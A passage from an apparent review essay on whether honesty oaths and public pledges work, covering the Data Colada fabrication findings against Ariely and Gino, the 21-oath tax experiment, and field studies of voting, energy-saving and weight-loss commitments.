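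Two more clues showed that someone had also tampered with the earlier readings. In the spreadsheet, the earlier readings for the first car are in Calibri for 6,744 customers and in Cambria for the other 6,744. The customers also come in pairs. Each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars has a Cambria counterpart whose four readings are all higher by less than 1,000 miles. The same is true of the 12 Calibri customers whose first car had gone more than 350,000 miles. Data Colada ran a million simulations of a real dataset, using assumptions that favored a match, and none produced two halves nearly this similar.

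Data Colada proposes that someone copied the Calibri rows and added a random number between 0 and 1,000 to each reading to hide the copying. This would also remove any rounding from the copies, and the Cambria readings do lack the round numbers that are common in the Calibri ones. If this is right, half of the customers in the study never existed, a computer generated the new mileage for the other half, and the experiment provides no evidence about where people should sign.

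Some things remain unexplained, including how the difference between the two groups got into the data and why the groups already differed before the experiment. PNAS retracted the paper in September 2021. The notice cited Data Colada's evidence, as Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* later reported.

Nobody has established who fabricated the insurance data. Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurance company, and Data Colada said the fabricator could have been Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the company. The file's properties list him as its creator. In February 2011 he emailed Mazar an earlier version, in which the effect ran in the wrong direction. When she asked about it, he replied that he had accidentally switched the labels of the two groups while rewriting them, and she switched them back. Data Colada has since said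 that none of his four co-authors fabricated these data.

Ariely agreed that there was a problem with the data but denied having caused it. In a response that Data Colada posted with its analysis, he wrote that the company had collected, entered and merged the data before sending them to him. He later said that an inquiry by his employer, Duke University, had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data.

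### The separate evidence on the first study

The retraction was about the insurance study. In June 2023, Data Colada published evidence that someone else had tampered with the first laboratory study as well. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) started with the order of the rows in the spreadsheet. The file was sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, but one participant number appeared twice and six neighboring rows were out of sequence. No way of sorting the file produces that order, so someone must have moved the rows or changed the numbers by hand.

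These eight rows strongly influenced the result. They were among the most extreme in their groups, and all of them supported the hypothesis. In these rows alone, travel claims differed hugely between people who signed at the top and people who signed at the bottom.

The Excel file also kept a trace of where its rows had originally been. Excel files include a list, called calcChain, of the order in which the program works out its formulas, and moving a row doesn't change its place in this list. One suspicious row belonged to participant 7, who was in the sign-at-the-bottom group. In calcChain, it came between the rows of participants 3 and 10, who were both in the no-signature group. Participant 7's row would belong there if that person had originally been in the no-signature group too. Other rows had apparently moved between groups in the same way, including one from the bottom group to the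 top group.

One of the rows seems to have moved only within its own group, which would not have changed the result, and Simonsohn and colleagues admit that they may not fully understand what the list shows in that case. But the rest of the pattern is hard to explain as an accident, since the rows that moved are also the ones with the extreme values.

According to Simonsohn and colleagues, Gino was the only author who helped collect and analyze the data for this study. They usually ask for comment before publishing, but they did not ask Gino because they presumed that Harvard, her employer, had already checked the claims. Gino denies committing research misconduct.

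### Gino's dismissal and lawsuit

Data Colada had sent Harvard Business School a report on four of Gino's papers in the fall of 2021, including the one on signing first. Harvard investigated, put her on leave and asked journals to retract the papers. It revoked her tenure in May 2025. *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025) reported that the decision followed an internal investigation that found falsified data in her research on why people lie and cheat.

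Gino sued Harvard and the three Data Colada bloggers in August 2023. A federal judge, Myong Joun, dismissed her defamation claims in September 2024. Her remaining claims against Harvard, including breach of contract and sex discrimination, were due to go to trial on December 7, 2026. On November 2, Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight claims, so there will be no trial, as Chavez (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*. He wrote that Harvard's decision to punish her had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis", but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct.

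The case isn't quite over. In late November Gino asked Joun to reconsider the contract claim, as Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) reported in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. She said the judge had applied the wrong standard. She also argues that Harvard's rules generally bar allegations more than six years old, which would rule out three of the four papers, including the one from 2012. Harvard treated those papers as recent enough because she had cited them within that time. This argument is about whether Harvard followed its own procedures and has no bearing on whether the data are sound.

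Harvard has its own legal claim against Gino. In October 2023 she wrote on her website that Harvard had investigated the wrong dataset and that she had found the right one on her computer. Harvard says she fabricated this file. Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, reviewed a report by a forensic expert hired by Harvard. The expert found the file on a copy of her laptop made in 2024 but not on a copy from 2021. The laptop's records showed that someone had copied the file from a USB drive in September 2023, and the expert concluded that someone had changed its date to 2010 by hand. Gino has taken the post down but has not withdrawn what she said in it. The court has not ruled on Harvard's claim or on its request for sanctions over evidence that it says she destroyed.

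On November 10, Data Colada extended its accusations to another paper. *Data Falsificada #5* (2026), by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, concerns a 2011 experiment in which teams folded T-shirts under outgoing or reserved leaders. Simmons and colleagues compared a data file Gino had created with an earlier one from a research assistant and found different T-shirt counts for 29 of the 159 people who appeared in both. The assistant had warned that the earlier file might contain errors. Simmons and colleagues think random errors could not explain the pattern and call it evidence of fraud.

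Harvard found that Gino committed misconduct and dismissed her for it. She still denies the misconduct, and no court has decided whether she committed it.

### The 2002 study of self-imposed deadlines

In the summer of 2026 a second well-known paper by Ariely was discredited, and it bears more directly on pledges than the first. In *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) asked whether people would set themselves deadlines with penalties to curb their procrastination, and whether doing so would help. Such a deadline is a small self-binding pledge.

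In the paper's main experiment, 60 people had three weeks to find errors in three long, dull documents. They earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. One group had to hand in a document every week, another chose its own deadlines, and the third had only a final deadline. People with weekly deadlines corrected 136 errors on average, those with only a final deadline corrected 71, and those who chose their own came in between. Many readers concluded that binding yourself helps, but less than being bound by someone else.

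Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the experiment with 124 people and doubled the payments and penalties. About nine in ten of the people who could choose their own deadlines set binding ones, usually spread over the three weeks. But the deadlines made no measurable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. An earlier run with 120 people had given almost the same result.

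The replication was not an exact copy. Ariely had told Hyndman and Bisin that he no longer had the instructions, and they moved the task from paper to a computer. Many participants never handed in all three documents, while the original paper mentioned no dropouts. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it was very unlikely to miss one as large as the original effect size of about 2.5.

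Other research gives little reason to expect a hidden benefit. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 experiment that offered people $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. About 40% of those with weekly targets succeeded, compared with more than 60% of those without them. This shows that extra deadlines can do harm, but because the experimenters set the targets, it doesn't directly show what happens when people set their own.

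Kyle Hyndman also had the original data, which had come from Ariely's email address in 2006, and passed them to Data Colada. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) noted that an effect size of 2.5 is larger than that of the height difference between men and women, which is about 1.8. They also found that 18 of the 20 people in the final-deadline group matched another participant exactly in the number of errors corrected in each of the three documents. The participant numbers in each matching pair were exactly ten apart.

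The original data also lacked patterns that real people produce. Someone who is good at finding errors in one document should be good at finding them in the next, but the correlations between documents ranged from only 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 in the replication. When participants estimated how many minutes they had spent, 85% of the answers in the replication were round numbers, compared with 12% in the original data, which is about what one would expect by chance.

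The paper's other main study compared grades in two sections of a course for executives, and the evidence of tampering there is more specific. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), by the same three researchers, shows that the final grades in one section were a simple average of each student's marks. In the other section, where students had set their own deadlines, this was true for 36 of 49 students. The other 13 had final grades that differed from their average by exactly 4, 6, 10 or 20 points. Twelve of these 13 differences supported the claim that students did better if they spread their deadlines out.

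A 2001 draft did not include that claim. The journal's reviewers asked for an analysis of this kind, and the published version included it. When Simonsohn and colleagues replaced the 13 grades with the ones the formula gives, they got the statistical result reported in the draft, so someone seems to have changed the grades between the two versions. Without the changes, students who chose to spread out their deadlines did worse than students who had no choice about it.

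Klaus Wertenbroch, the paper's co-author, responded that the evidence of tampering was convincing and that much or all of the data was false. He had never had access to the data, which Data Colada also believes. He asked *Psychological Science* to retract the paper. The editor received his request on July 23, and the journal issued the retraction on September 2, 2026.

In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data. He said neither his records nor his memory were good enough to explain them, and that he would cooperate with the journal. In a video on August 31, he said the data "cannot be trusted" and that he wasn't sure how this had happened. The spreadsheets list him as the last person to save them. Data Colada has not said who altered the data, and nobody has established who did.

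Wertenbroch also distinguished whether people want to bind themselves from whether binding works. In the replication, most people who could set themselves costly deadlines did so, and Wertenbroch notes that other studies have found the same demand. The finding that binding works did not replicate. A long list of signatures on a pledge may therefore show that many researchers would like help resisting a future temptation, without showing that the pledge will provide it.

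### What the result on signatures covers

Kristal and colleagues compared people who signed a form before reporting with people who signed it afterward, and found no difference in cheating. Because everyone in this comparison signed, the result would have been the same if a signature reduced cheating equally in either position. The comparison therefore shows that moving the signature doesn't help, but it can't show whether signing itself reduces cheating.

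There is much less evidence on how signing compares with not signing. In the die-rolling experiment, people who signed nothing gave similar reports to people who signed at the bottom. The first study of 2012 found the same, but its data are no longer very reliable. In an unpublished experiment by the original authors, people who signed first were more honest than people who saw no statement. Kristal and colleagues thought this was too little evidence to support a conclusion. They explicitly made no claim about honor codes, oaths or honesty statements in general. A later experiment that tested 21 oaths provides better evidence on whether those work.

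## How the wording of an oath affects honesty

An honesty oath is a promise to be truthful, made before the chance to cheat arises. To test one, researchers randomly choose some participants to make the promise, then ask everyone to report something like a die roll or their own score, knowing they will earn more if they exaggerate. The researchers then compare cheating between those who promised and those who promised nothing. Most of the experiments on where to sign a form lacked this comparison.

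### The experiment with 21 oaths

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 oaths in a single experiment. Forty-four researchers who study dishonesty proposed 98 ideas, removed the duplicates, rated the rest and settled on 20. The team added a plain baseline oath, "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study", and most of the other 20 added something to that sentence. The experiment ran online with 21,506 participants, all from the United Kingdom or the United States. About 900 to 1,000 people saw each oath, and 953 saw none.

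Participants sorted numbers into odd and even in four rounds of up to 30 seconds, earning a penny for every second they had left. They then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount as a "tax" to the Red Cross. The average income was 49 pence, so a typical participant could gain about 17 pence by reporting no income. Compliance is reported income divided by actual income.

Without an oath, compliance averaged 82.3%, and 31.3% of people reported less than they had earned. With an oath, compliance averaged 86.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. The effect size was 0.09, less than half the usual threshold for a small effect. Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased compliance after correcting for multiple comparisons, with estimated gains of 4.5 to 8.5 points.

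The table gives the results for some of the oaths.

| Oath | Average compliance (%) | People who underreported (%) | Significantly better than no oath? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 31.3 | |
| Baseline oath | 85.0 | 27.5 | No |
| Names the act of reporting income from the task | 89.7 | 18.5 | Yes |
| Adds that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4 | 21.5 | Yes |
| Adds that dishonest reports mean less money for the Red Cross | 88.5 | 22.2 | Yes |
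| Adds that honest reports mean more money for the Red Cross | 85.6 | 25.8 | No |
| Adds that 89% of people in similar studies were honest | 86.7 | 23.4 | Yes |
| Adds "I am an honest person" | 84.7 | 27.8 | No |
| Swears "upon my honor" | 84.5 | 28.1 | No |
| Adds "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7 | 28.8 | No |

Luck probably contributed to the top oath's result, since it was the best of 21. When Zickfeld and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect fell from 8.5 points to 7.4, which is still a large change for one sentence. The share of people who reported no income fell by about half, from 9.4% to 4.8%.

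Press coverage concentrated on the most effective oath. The Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* reported that a well-worded and well-timed oath cut the lost tax by almost 50%. The average oath reduced the loss by about half as much as the best one. About 75% of participants were fully honest. The society gave this share as 86%, which is the average compliance.

Ariely and Mazar, who co-wrote the retracted signature study, were among the many co-authors. Only Zickfeld had access to the data when the team collected its forecasts of the results. The data are now public.

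### Specific acts and general virtues

The most successful oath changed the baseline oath only slightly, replacing "in this study" with "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Oaths that spelled out the rule or defined dishonesty also did well, averaging 88.0% compliance. Those that appealed to trust, empathy or community averaged 84.1%, and the one about earning the trust of fellow citizens did barely better than no oath.

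Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when a situation is ambiguous. Someone who promised "honest information in this study" could decide that the promise only covered the survey questions. It's harder to find an excuse after promising to be honest about one specific number. Zickfeld and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which specific rules reduced dishonesty more than general ones.

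The evidence that wording matters is weaker than the title of the journal version, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), suggests. The oath that named the act beat the baseline oath by an estimated 5.2 points, and the one that said misreporting was forbidden beat it by 4.4, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Results did vary significantly across the groups, but that test apparently included the group with no oath. Specific wording is probably better than general wording, but settling the question would take a new experiment that compares the two directly.

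Some differences are also hard to explain by how specific the wording was. Telling people that dishonesty would cost the Red Cross money gave 88.5% compliance, while telling them that honesty would bring it money gave 85.6%, though the two statements are equally specific. People may be more motivated to avoid doing harm than to do good, or the gap may be due to chance.

No group of forecasters was good at predicting which oaths would work. Before seeing any results, 34 of the collaborators forecast the effect of each oath. Their average forecasts correlated at only 0.07 with the actual effects, compared with 0.17 or 0.18 for outside behavioral scientists, finance workers and the general public. With only 21 oaths, these correlations are imprecise, so the experts may have had some skill that went undetected. They were better at judging how large the effects would be. The collaborators' forecasts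 were off by 3.5 points on average, compared with 8.8 for the general public. An expert's opinion that a pledge is well worded therefore seems to be weak evidence that it will work, though the same expert may be right that the effect will be small.

The oaths also helped most among people who were more likely to cheat. Men complied less than women on average (83.1% against 88.4%), and the oaths tended to have a larger effect on men. People who scored high on a personality measure of honesty were more compliant to begin with. If voluntary pledges also help most among people who are more likely to cheat, those people may be the least likely to sign one.

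### Retyping the promise and the time that follows

Zickfeld and colleagues asked about half of the people who saw an oath to tick a box and the rest to retype it. Compliance was 85.8% with ticking and 86.7% with retyping, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider for the oath that named the act, with 86.9% compliance for ticking and 92.4% for retyping. But only two of the 21 oaths showed a clear advantage for retyping, and the team found no significant evidence overall that the benefit of retyping varied between oaths.

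Peer, Mazar and colleagues found more support for retyping in *Honesty pledges* (2023). Participants searched grids for two numbers that add up to 10 and earned money for each grid they said they had solved. In the third of four experiments, with 1,498 people, every form of the pledge reduced the number of grids people claimed. Retyping the pledge reduced claims more than ticking a box did, with an effect size of 0.11. People who retyped it also remembered it much better, but that didn't account for their greater honesty. Ariely co-authored this paper too. It appeared in a journal as *How pledges reduce dishonesty* (2024), and the journal later published a corrigendum.

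The fourth experiment, with 1,505 people, tested whether the effect lasts. Participants worked through 15 grids, watched a five-minute video and then worked through 15 more. In the first set, people who had made no promise claimed to have solved 40% of the grids, compared with 33% of those who had ticked a box and 28% of those who had retyped the pledge. After the video, the figures were 41%, 36% and 29%. The retyped pledge kept nearly all of its effect, but the effect of ticking a box faded, and by the last few grids people who had ticked it were claiming almost as many as those who had made no promise. When people ticked the box again before the second set, they claimed 31% of those grids rather than 36%.

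Timing may also have mattered in the 21-oath experiment. Average compliance was 87.4% among people who took the oath just before reporting their income, 85.0% among those who took it before a number-sorting task that lasted at most two minutes, and 82.3% among those who took no oath. The gain was therefore about 5 points when the oath came just before the report and less than 3 when it came before the task. Zickfeld and colleagues treat the difference between the two timings as too small to matter, because they had decided in advance to disregard effects below about 5 points. By that standard, the average effect of the oaths is also too small to matter. If the difference is real, though, putting the short task between the oath and the report reduced the oaths' effect by almost half.

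### Declarations that had no effect or backfired

*Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024) tested two declarations like those universities and companies use. A computer drew a number from one to six, and participants received €5 if they reported a five. The analysis covered the 691 people who drew another number and so could gain by lying. One group signed the sentence "I hereby acknowledge the principles of ethically sound behavior." Another promised not to violate the rules in the instructions, on a form that warned of exclusion from future experiments. Of those who signed nothing, 32.5% lied, compared with 31.1% and 31.3% of those who signed the two declarations.

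The team's earlier paper, *Content Matters* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2019), reported a laboratory experiment in which a morally charged declaration made people more truthful, while a neutral one that threatened punishment made them less truthful. Referees raised concerns about statistical power and about participants guessing what the experimenters wanted. The researchers redesigned the experiment, registered their plans in advance, and found neither effect.

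This null result contradicts the 21-oath experiment less than it seems to. Each of Cagala and colleagues' comparisons has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a drop like the one in the tax game, where 31% of people underreported without an oath and about 25% did with one. Their participants also signed at the start of the session and then spent 15 minutes on a survey about inheritance tax before they had a chance to lie. Neither declaration mentioned reporting a number truthfully, so the wording was closer to the weaker oaths in the tax game than to the best one. The €5 prize was roughly 30 times what a typical participant could gain by cheating in that game.

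Cagala and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which a signed oath to tell the truth made no difference in a game with neutrally worded instructions. They add that the oath's effect may depend on whether the instructions call a false statement a lie. This fits the idea that an oath works better when people can't miss that it applies to what they are about to do.

An oath can also increase cheating. Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams: Evidence from a Field Experiment*, looked for copying between students in neighboring seats during real university exams. Signing an honesty declaration doubled cheating relative to the control group, while close monitoring eliminated it. Follow-up experiments suggested that the declaration had weakened the norm of academic honesty, perhaps because students took it as a sign that many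 others were cheating. In another randomized study, *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?*, honesty statements had no significant effect on exam scores, but this result is less informative because scores are only a rough indicator of cheating.

### Commitment to a norm and commitment to people

The meta-analysis *Committed (dis)honesty* (2024) combined 445 results from 121 articles, with 91,683 participants in 33 countries. The experiments varied how committed people felt, either to honesty as a norm or to other people. Oaths and pledges made people more honest (effect size 0.27), while feeling committed to another person or a group made them slightly less honest (−0.17).

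The estimate for oaths is probably too high. Zickfeld and colleagues note that it fell to as low as 0.14 after corrections for journals' bias toward positive results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven preregistered experiments with 7,566 people. The effect size was 0.13, and the oath backfired in one experiment. In the 21-oath experiment, the effect size was 0.09. The better evidence therefore suggests an effect size of around 0.1. For something that about a third of people do, that is a reduction of 4 to 5 percentage points.

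*Committed Dishonesty*, an earlier draft of the meta-analysis by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, discusses why ties to other people might encourage lying. Members of a group can give each other excuses and share the blame. The more people someone works with, the more likely it is that one of them is already cheating. The draft cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case in which loyalty to a company probably helped a fraud continue.

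The seven preregistered experiments found no credible evidence that commitment to another person increases dishonesty, so this half of the meta-analysis is less secure. They did find that an oath had less effect on people who were also committed to somebody else, and the remaining effect could have been zero. Most people who sign a professional pledge feel some loyalty to their colleagues and employer, so this finding may matter more for them than the average effect of an oath.

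### Whether people keep promises for their own sake

Promises between two people seem to have larger effects than signed declarations. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) had players exchange messages before a game in which they did best by coordinating. When all the players had signed an oath to tell the truth, coordination rose by nearly 50% and their messages were more truthful. However, no player could gain much by breaking the oath, since everybody wanted to coordinate.

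Economists have proposed two explanations for why people keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg argued in 2006 that a promise raises the other person's expectations, and that people feel guilty about disappointing them. The other explanation is that people simply like to keep their word. The two are hard to tell apart because a promise normally creates both an expectation and an obligation.

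Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises because they feel guilty about disappointing others' expectations or because they prefer to keep their word. Pairs of participants exchanged messages, and many promised to be generous if they got to decide how to divide the money. The experimenter then gave some of the deciders a new partner, who had received a promise from someone else and didn't know about the switch. The new partner expected as much generosity as the old one had, but the decider had promised this person nothing. If people kept promises out of guilt about expectations, the deciders should have honored the other player's promise as much as their own. Expectations created by someone else's promise did not make them more generous, and Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their own promises.

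Critics point out that Vanberg didn't use the same game as Charness and Dufwenberg, so guilt may still play a part in other situations. If Vanberg is right, a signer may feel bound by a pledge even when nobody is relying on it. But participants in Vanberg's experiment, like those in the low-balling studies, had just made their promises to one person, so the result may not apply to a pledge addressed to the public.

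### Small stakes in the laboratory and large ones on tax returns

Everyone who took an oath in the tax game knew within minutes what keeping it would involve, and would lose only pennies by keeping it. Over half of the participants also guessed the purpose of the study, which may have led some to behave better than they otherwise would. Zickfeld and colleagues caution that real incomes and taxes are much larger, and Peer and colleagues say they can't generalize to situations where people could gain far more by cheating. Zickfeld and colleagues describe the results of field tests on taxes, exams and insurance as mixed or null.

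The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, has reported a much more favorable result. According to Peer and colleagues, it ran a 12-month randomized trial in which businesses had to agree to a declaration before filling in an online sales-tax return. The authority credited the change with an extra £200 million from 1.5 million businesses, at a one-off cost of £8,000. That is about £130 per business, so an effect too small to notice in a laboratory could still be worth having at this scale. The declaration was specific and came directly before the form, which fits what worked in the laboratory. But it also warned of financial penalties and prosecution for false information, so some or all of the extra money may have come from businesses that were afraid of being caught.

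## What an audience adds to a promise, and when announcing replaces acting

In most of the oath experiments, people made their promise to a researcher they would probably never meet again. A public pledge has a larger audience, which may include colleagues, friends and rivals. This audience can make the signer more likely to act, because backing out is embarrassing and may make them trust her less, a pressure psychologists call accountability. But people can also give her credit as soon as she signs. If she wanted others to see her as someone who cares about a cause, she already has part of what she wanted and may have less reason to do the work.

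A simple model shows when each effect would win. Suppose a person acts if her own motivation $m$ is greater than the cost $c$. Let $L$ be what she would lose in reputation if people found out that she had backed out, and let $p$ be the chance that they would. Let $k$ be the motivation she loses because she has already received credit. After announcing her plan, she acts if

$$m - k + pL > c$$

Announcing therefore helps only if $pL$ is larger than $k$. Suppose losing face would be as bad for her as 20 hours of extra work, and the chance that anyone would notice is one in ten. The audience then adds 2 hours' worth of motivation. If the congratulations she received removed 3 hours' worth, she is less likely to act than if she had told nobody.

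### Public commitments to a judgment and to saving energy

Early research on public commitment tested whether people would stick to an opinion. In an experiment Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard published in 1955, students compared the lengths of lines after seeing what looked like other students' answers, many of them wrong. Some students first wrote their own answer on a sheet they would sign and hand in. Others wrote it on a sheet they would throw away or on an erasable pad, and some wrote nothing.

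Students who wrote nothing went along with the group's wrong answers about 25% of the time, compared with 16% for those who used the erasable pad and about 6% for those who wrote on paper. The rate for paper was about the same whether or not anyone would see the sheet, so writing the answer down made a large difference and an audience seemed to add nothing. But each group had only about a dozen students, the experiment took a single session, and students gave up very little by sticking to a correct answer.

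Michael Pallak and colleagues found a bigger role for the audience when they studied household energy use in Iowa in the 1970s. Interviewers asked homeowners to try to use less energy, telling some that their names would appear in public as participants and promising others anonymity. Meter readings over the following weeks showed that homeowners who expected publicity used less energy than the others. Those promised anonymity used no less than a comparison group.

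Cialdini describes a later Iowa study in *Influence*. Homeowners who expected the local newspaper to name them used 12.2% less natural gas in the first month. The researchers then wrote to say that the newspaper would not name them, and the savings rose to 15.5% for the rest of the winter. This suggests that fear of losing face was not the families' only motive. Perhaps they had got used to cooler rooms, or had come to see themselves as people who save energy. A promise about something people do every day may need an audience only until the behavior becomes a habit, but someone who pledges to resign if an employer crosses some line has no chance to form one.

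In *Commitment and Behavior Change*, Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of commitments to protect the environment. They concluded that commitments change behavior in both the short and the long term, especially when compared with a control group, which suggests that commitments have less of an advantage over other ways of encouraging people. They also described earlier results as mixed and said that researchers still need to better understand why commitment works when it does. Commitments may work better for saving energy than for other behaviors, since an older review, *Can Commitment Change Behavior?* (Katzev and Wang, 1994), found the best evidence for commitments to conserve resources.

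### Hotel guests and young voters

In 2013, Katie Baca-Motes and colleagues published a field experiment with 2,416 hotel guests. Some guests made a short, specific commitment at check-in to reuse their towels and received a "Friend of the Earth" lapel pin. This made them over 25% more likely to hang up at least one towel for reuse. The pin showed other people that the guest had made a commitment, but guests did not know that anyone was tracking their towels, so fear of exposure can't explain much of the effect. However, the promise only had to last for a hotel stay.

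Costa, Schaffner and Prevost (2018), in *Walking the walk?*, tested pledges on a larger scale and checked the results against official voting records. During the 2016 elections, organizers from an environmental campaign approached people on college campuses in Pennsylvania and Colorado. They asked people to sign a card pledging to vote in randomly chosen shifts, and a form saying they would like a reminder about the election in the others. People signed between six days and six weeks before the Colorado vote.

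In Colorado, 65.0% of the 4,374 people who pledged went on to vote, compared with 60.8% of the 1,841 who signed the other form. The pledge effect was therefore only about 4 percentage points. If the two groups were alike, about 94 of every 100 pledgers who voted would also have voted if they had signed the other form.

The result in Pennsylvania was less clear. Many people there signed after the voter registration deadline, so Costa and colleagues concentrated on those who could still vote in the primary. Turnout was 39.1% among pledgers and 34.6% among the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap shrank from 4.5 points to 2.4 when they adjusted for which organizer had approached each person. Combining the two states gives an effect of 3.7 points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 6.4.

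Almost all of the effect came from people with no record of voting. Pledging raised their turnout by 5.6 percentage points across the two states. Among people who had voted before, the difference was 0.6 points in Colorado and −2.4 in Pennsylvania, neither distinguishable from zero. This fits Bem's self-perception theory, which applies mainly to people whose views are still unsettled. It also suggests that pledging will have little effect on people who have long done what they are pledging to do.

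People in both groups signed a form in front of an organizer, so these trials measure what a promise adds when an audience is already present. Shortly before the election, pledgers received a reminder card that said "Remember your pledge to vote", while the others received one that only mentioned the election. The 3.7 points are therefore the combined effect of making a promise and being reminded of it.

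Other election experiments have changed the audience without asking for a promise. Costa and colleagues mention a trial by Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer in which mailings that applied social pressure raised turnout by up to 6.3 points more than an appeal to civic duty. The strongest mailing showed people whether they and their neighbors had voted in the past, with a notice that an updated list would follow after the election. The two results come from different elections and different kinds of voters, but telling people that their neighbors would find out whether they had voted seems to have worked at least as well as having them promise to vote.

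### Weight-loss goals on a noticeboard

*The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change in adults* (Coupe, Peters and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ten trials of commitments without money at stake, most of them written contracts. In three randomized trials with 409 people, those who signed contracts lost 1.5 kg more than the comparison groups within six months. In two trials with 302 people, the difference after a year was 1.7 kg, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 3.4 kg.

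These averages are very weak evidence about commitment because the people who signed contracts also received a full weight-loss program, with goals, feedback and regular support, while the comparison groups received little or nothing. Only two of the ten trials compared the same program with and without a commitment. One found no significant difference after about three months, when people with a contract had lost 4.5% of their weight and people without one 3.7%.

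The other trial, by Prashanth Nyer and Stephanie Dellande, is the most useful one here because it varied how long the promise was public. It followed 211 women in a 16-week program in India. Some had their goals posted on a noticeboard at the gym for the full 16 weeks, some for only the first three weeks, and some not at all. After four months, women who had made a public commitment had achieved 96.6% of their goal on average, compared with 88.9% for those who had not. After six months, when the postings had been down for about two months, the figures were 89.1% and 81.4%. (The review also describes these numbers as the share of women who reached their goal, but an average makes more sense.)

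Leaving the goals up for 16 weeks rather than three added 4.7 percentage points after two months, 5.8 after four and 8.4 after six. This is some of the better evidence that an audience helps while it is there, and perhaps for a while afterward. A gym is a favorable setting because the people who read the noticeboard can also see whether the promise is being kept. But the researchers excluded women who did not want their goals posted, so the result may not apply to people who would rather keep a promise private. Coupe and colleagues also rated the trial at high risk of bias from missing data.

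Who witnesses the contract also seems to matter, though the evidence is thin. Involving participants' husbands made no significant difference to weight loss within six months in either of the two trials that tested this. In a third trial, people lost weight faster when peers, relatives or friends co-signed their contracts, but the researchers did not publish the figures.

Contracts also seemed to change what people said they ate more than how much they moved. In one trial of 349 women, those who signed contracts reported cutting 274 calories a day after four months, while the comparison group reported cutting 69. Their physical activity did not increase. In the two trials that measured activity with pedometers or motion sensors, contracts had no effect on it. Diet may be easier to change, but people also reported their own eating while a device recorded their movement, and someone who has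 signed a contract in front of a counselor has a reason to report eating less.

### Announcing a plan and feeling closer to the goal

The case against announcing a goal comes mostly from research on identity. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer helped develop symbolic self-completion theory. According to the theory, people who want to become a certain kind of person, such as a good lawyer, scientist or parent, collect signs of being that person. These can be skills, titles, possessions or just things they say about themselves, and they count for more once other people have noticed them. Stating an intention can itself be a sign, so a student who tells others she will read law journals may feel more like a lawyer before she has opened one.

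*When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments at German universities that tested whether people act less on their intentions when others know about them. In the first, 49 psychology students wrote down two study plans for the coming week, such as studying more statistics. The experimenter read some students' plans, supposedly to check that they had understood the instructions, and told the others that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose plans nobody had read said they had acted on them on 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.9 days for students whose plans had been read (effect size 0.60).

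The second experiment measured behavior directly. Law students rated how strongly they intended to make the best possible use of educational opportunities in law. They then had 45 minutes to work on criminal cases, in what they thought was a separate study. Students worked for 41.5 minutes if the experimenter had checked their answer and 45.7 minutes if she had ignored it. The effect size was 1.10, though the difference was only about four minutes.

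In the third experiment, psychology students said whether they intended to watch recordings of therapy sessions, and later had a chance to watch a 40-minute one. Among those who wanted to become clinical psychologists, students whose intention the experimenter had noticed watched for 29.5 minutes and the others for 34.2. On the usual two-sided test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The effect was concentrated among students who said they would change universities for better training. They watched for 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their intention and 39 if she had not. Being noticed made no difference for the less committed students.

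That last comparison included 13 people and had an effect size of 2.96. An effect this large from such a small group is probably considerably exaggerated. All four experiments together had 168 participants, and most of their groups were far smaller than the 86 people needed to detect a typical effect. No direct replication seems to have appeared since 2009.

The fourth experiment was meant to show why announcing a plan reduces effort. Twenty-four law students wrote down three plans for advancing their careers. Half told their plans to a small group, while the rest rated pictures of landscapes. Those who had shared their plans then said they felt more like jurists than the others did. But they had also spent that time talking about law careers and listening to other students' plans, which might have had the same effect. And nobody measured what the students did next, so the experiment doesn't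 show whether the feeling is linked to less work.

The popular advice to keep goals secret therefore rests on very little evidence. The experiments are still relevant to professional pledges because they involved people who badly wanted to belong to a profession, and many researchers who sign a pledge about AI risk probably see themselves as responsible scientists.

### Recognition for good deeds and token support

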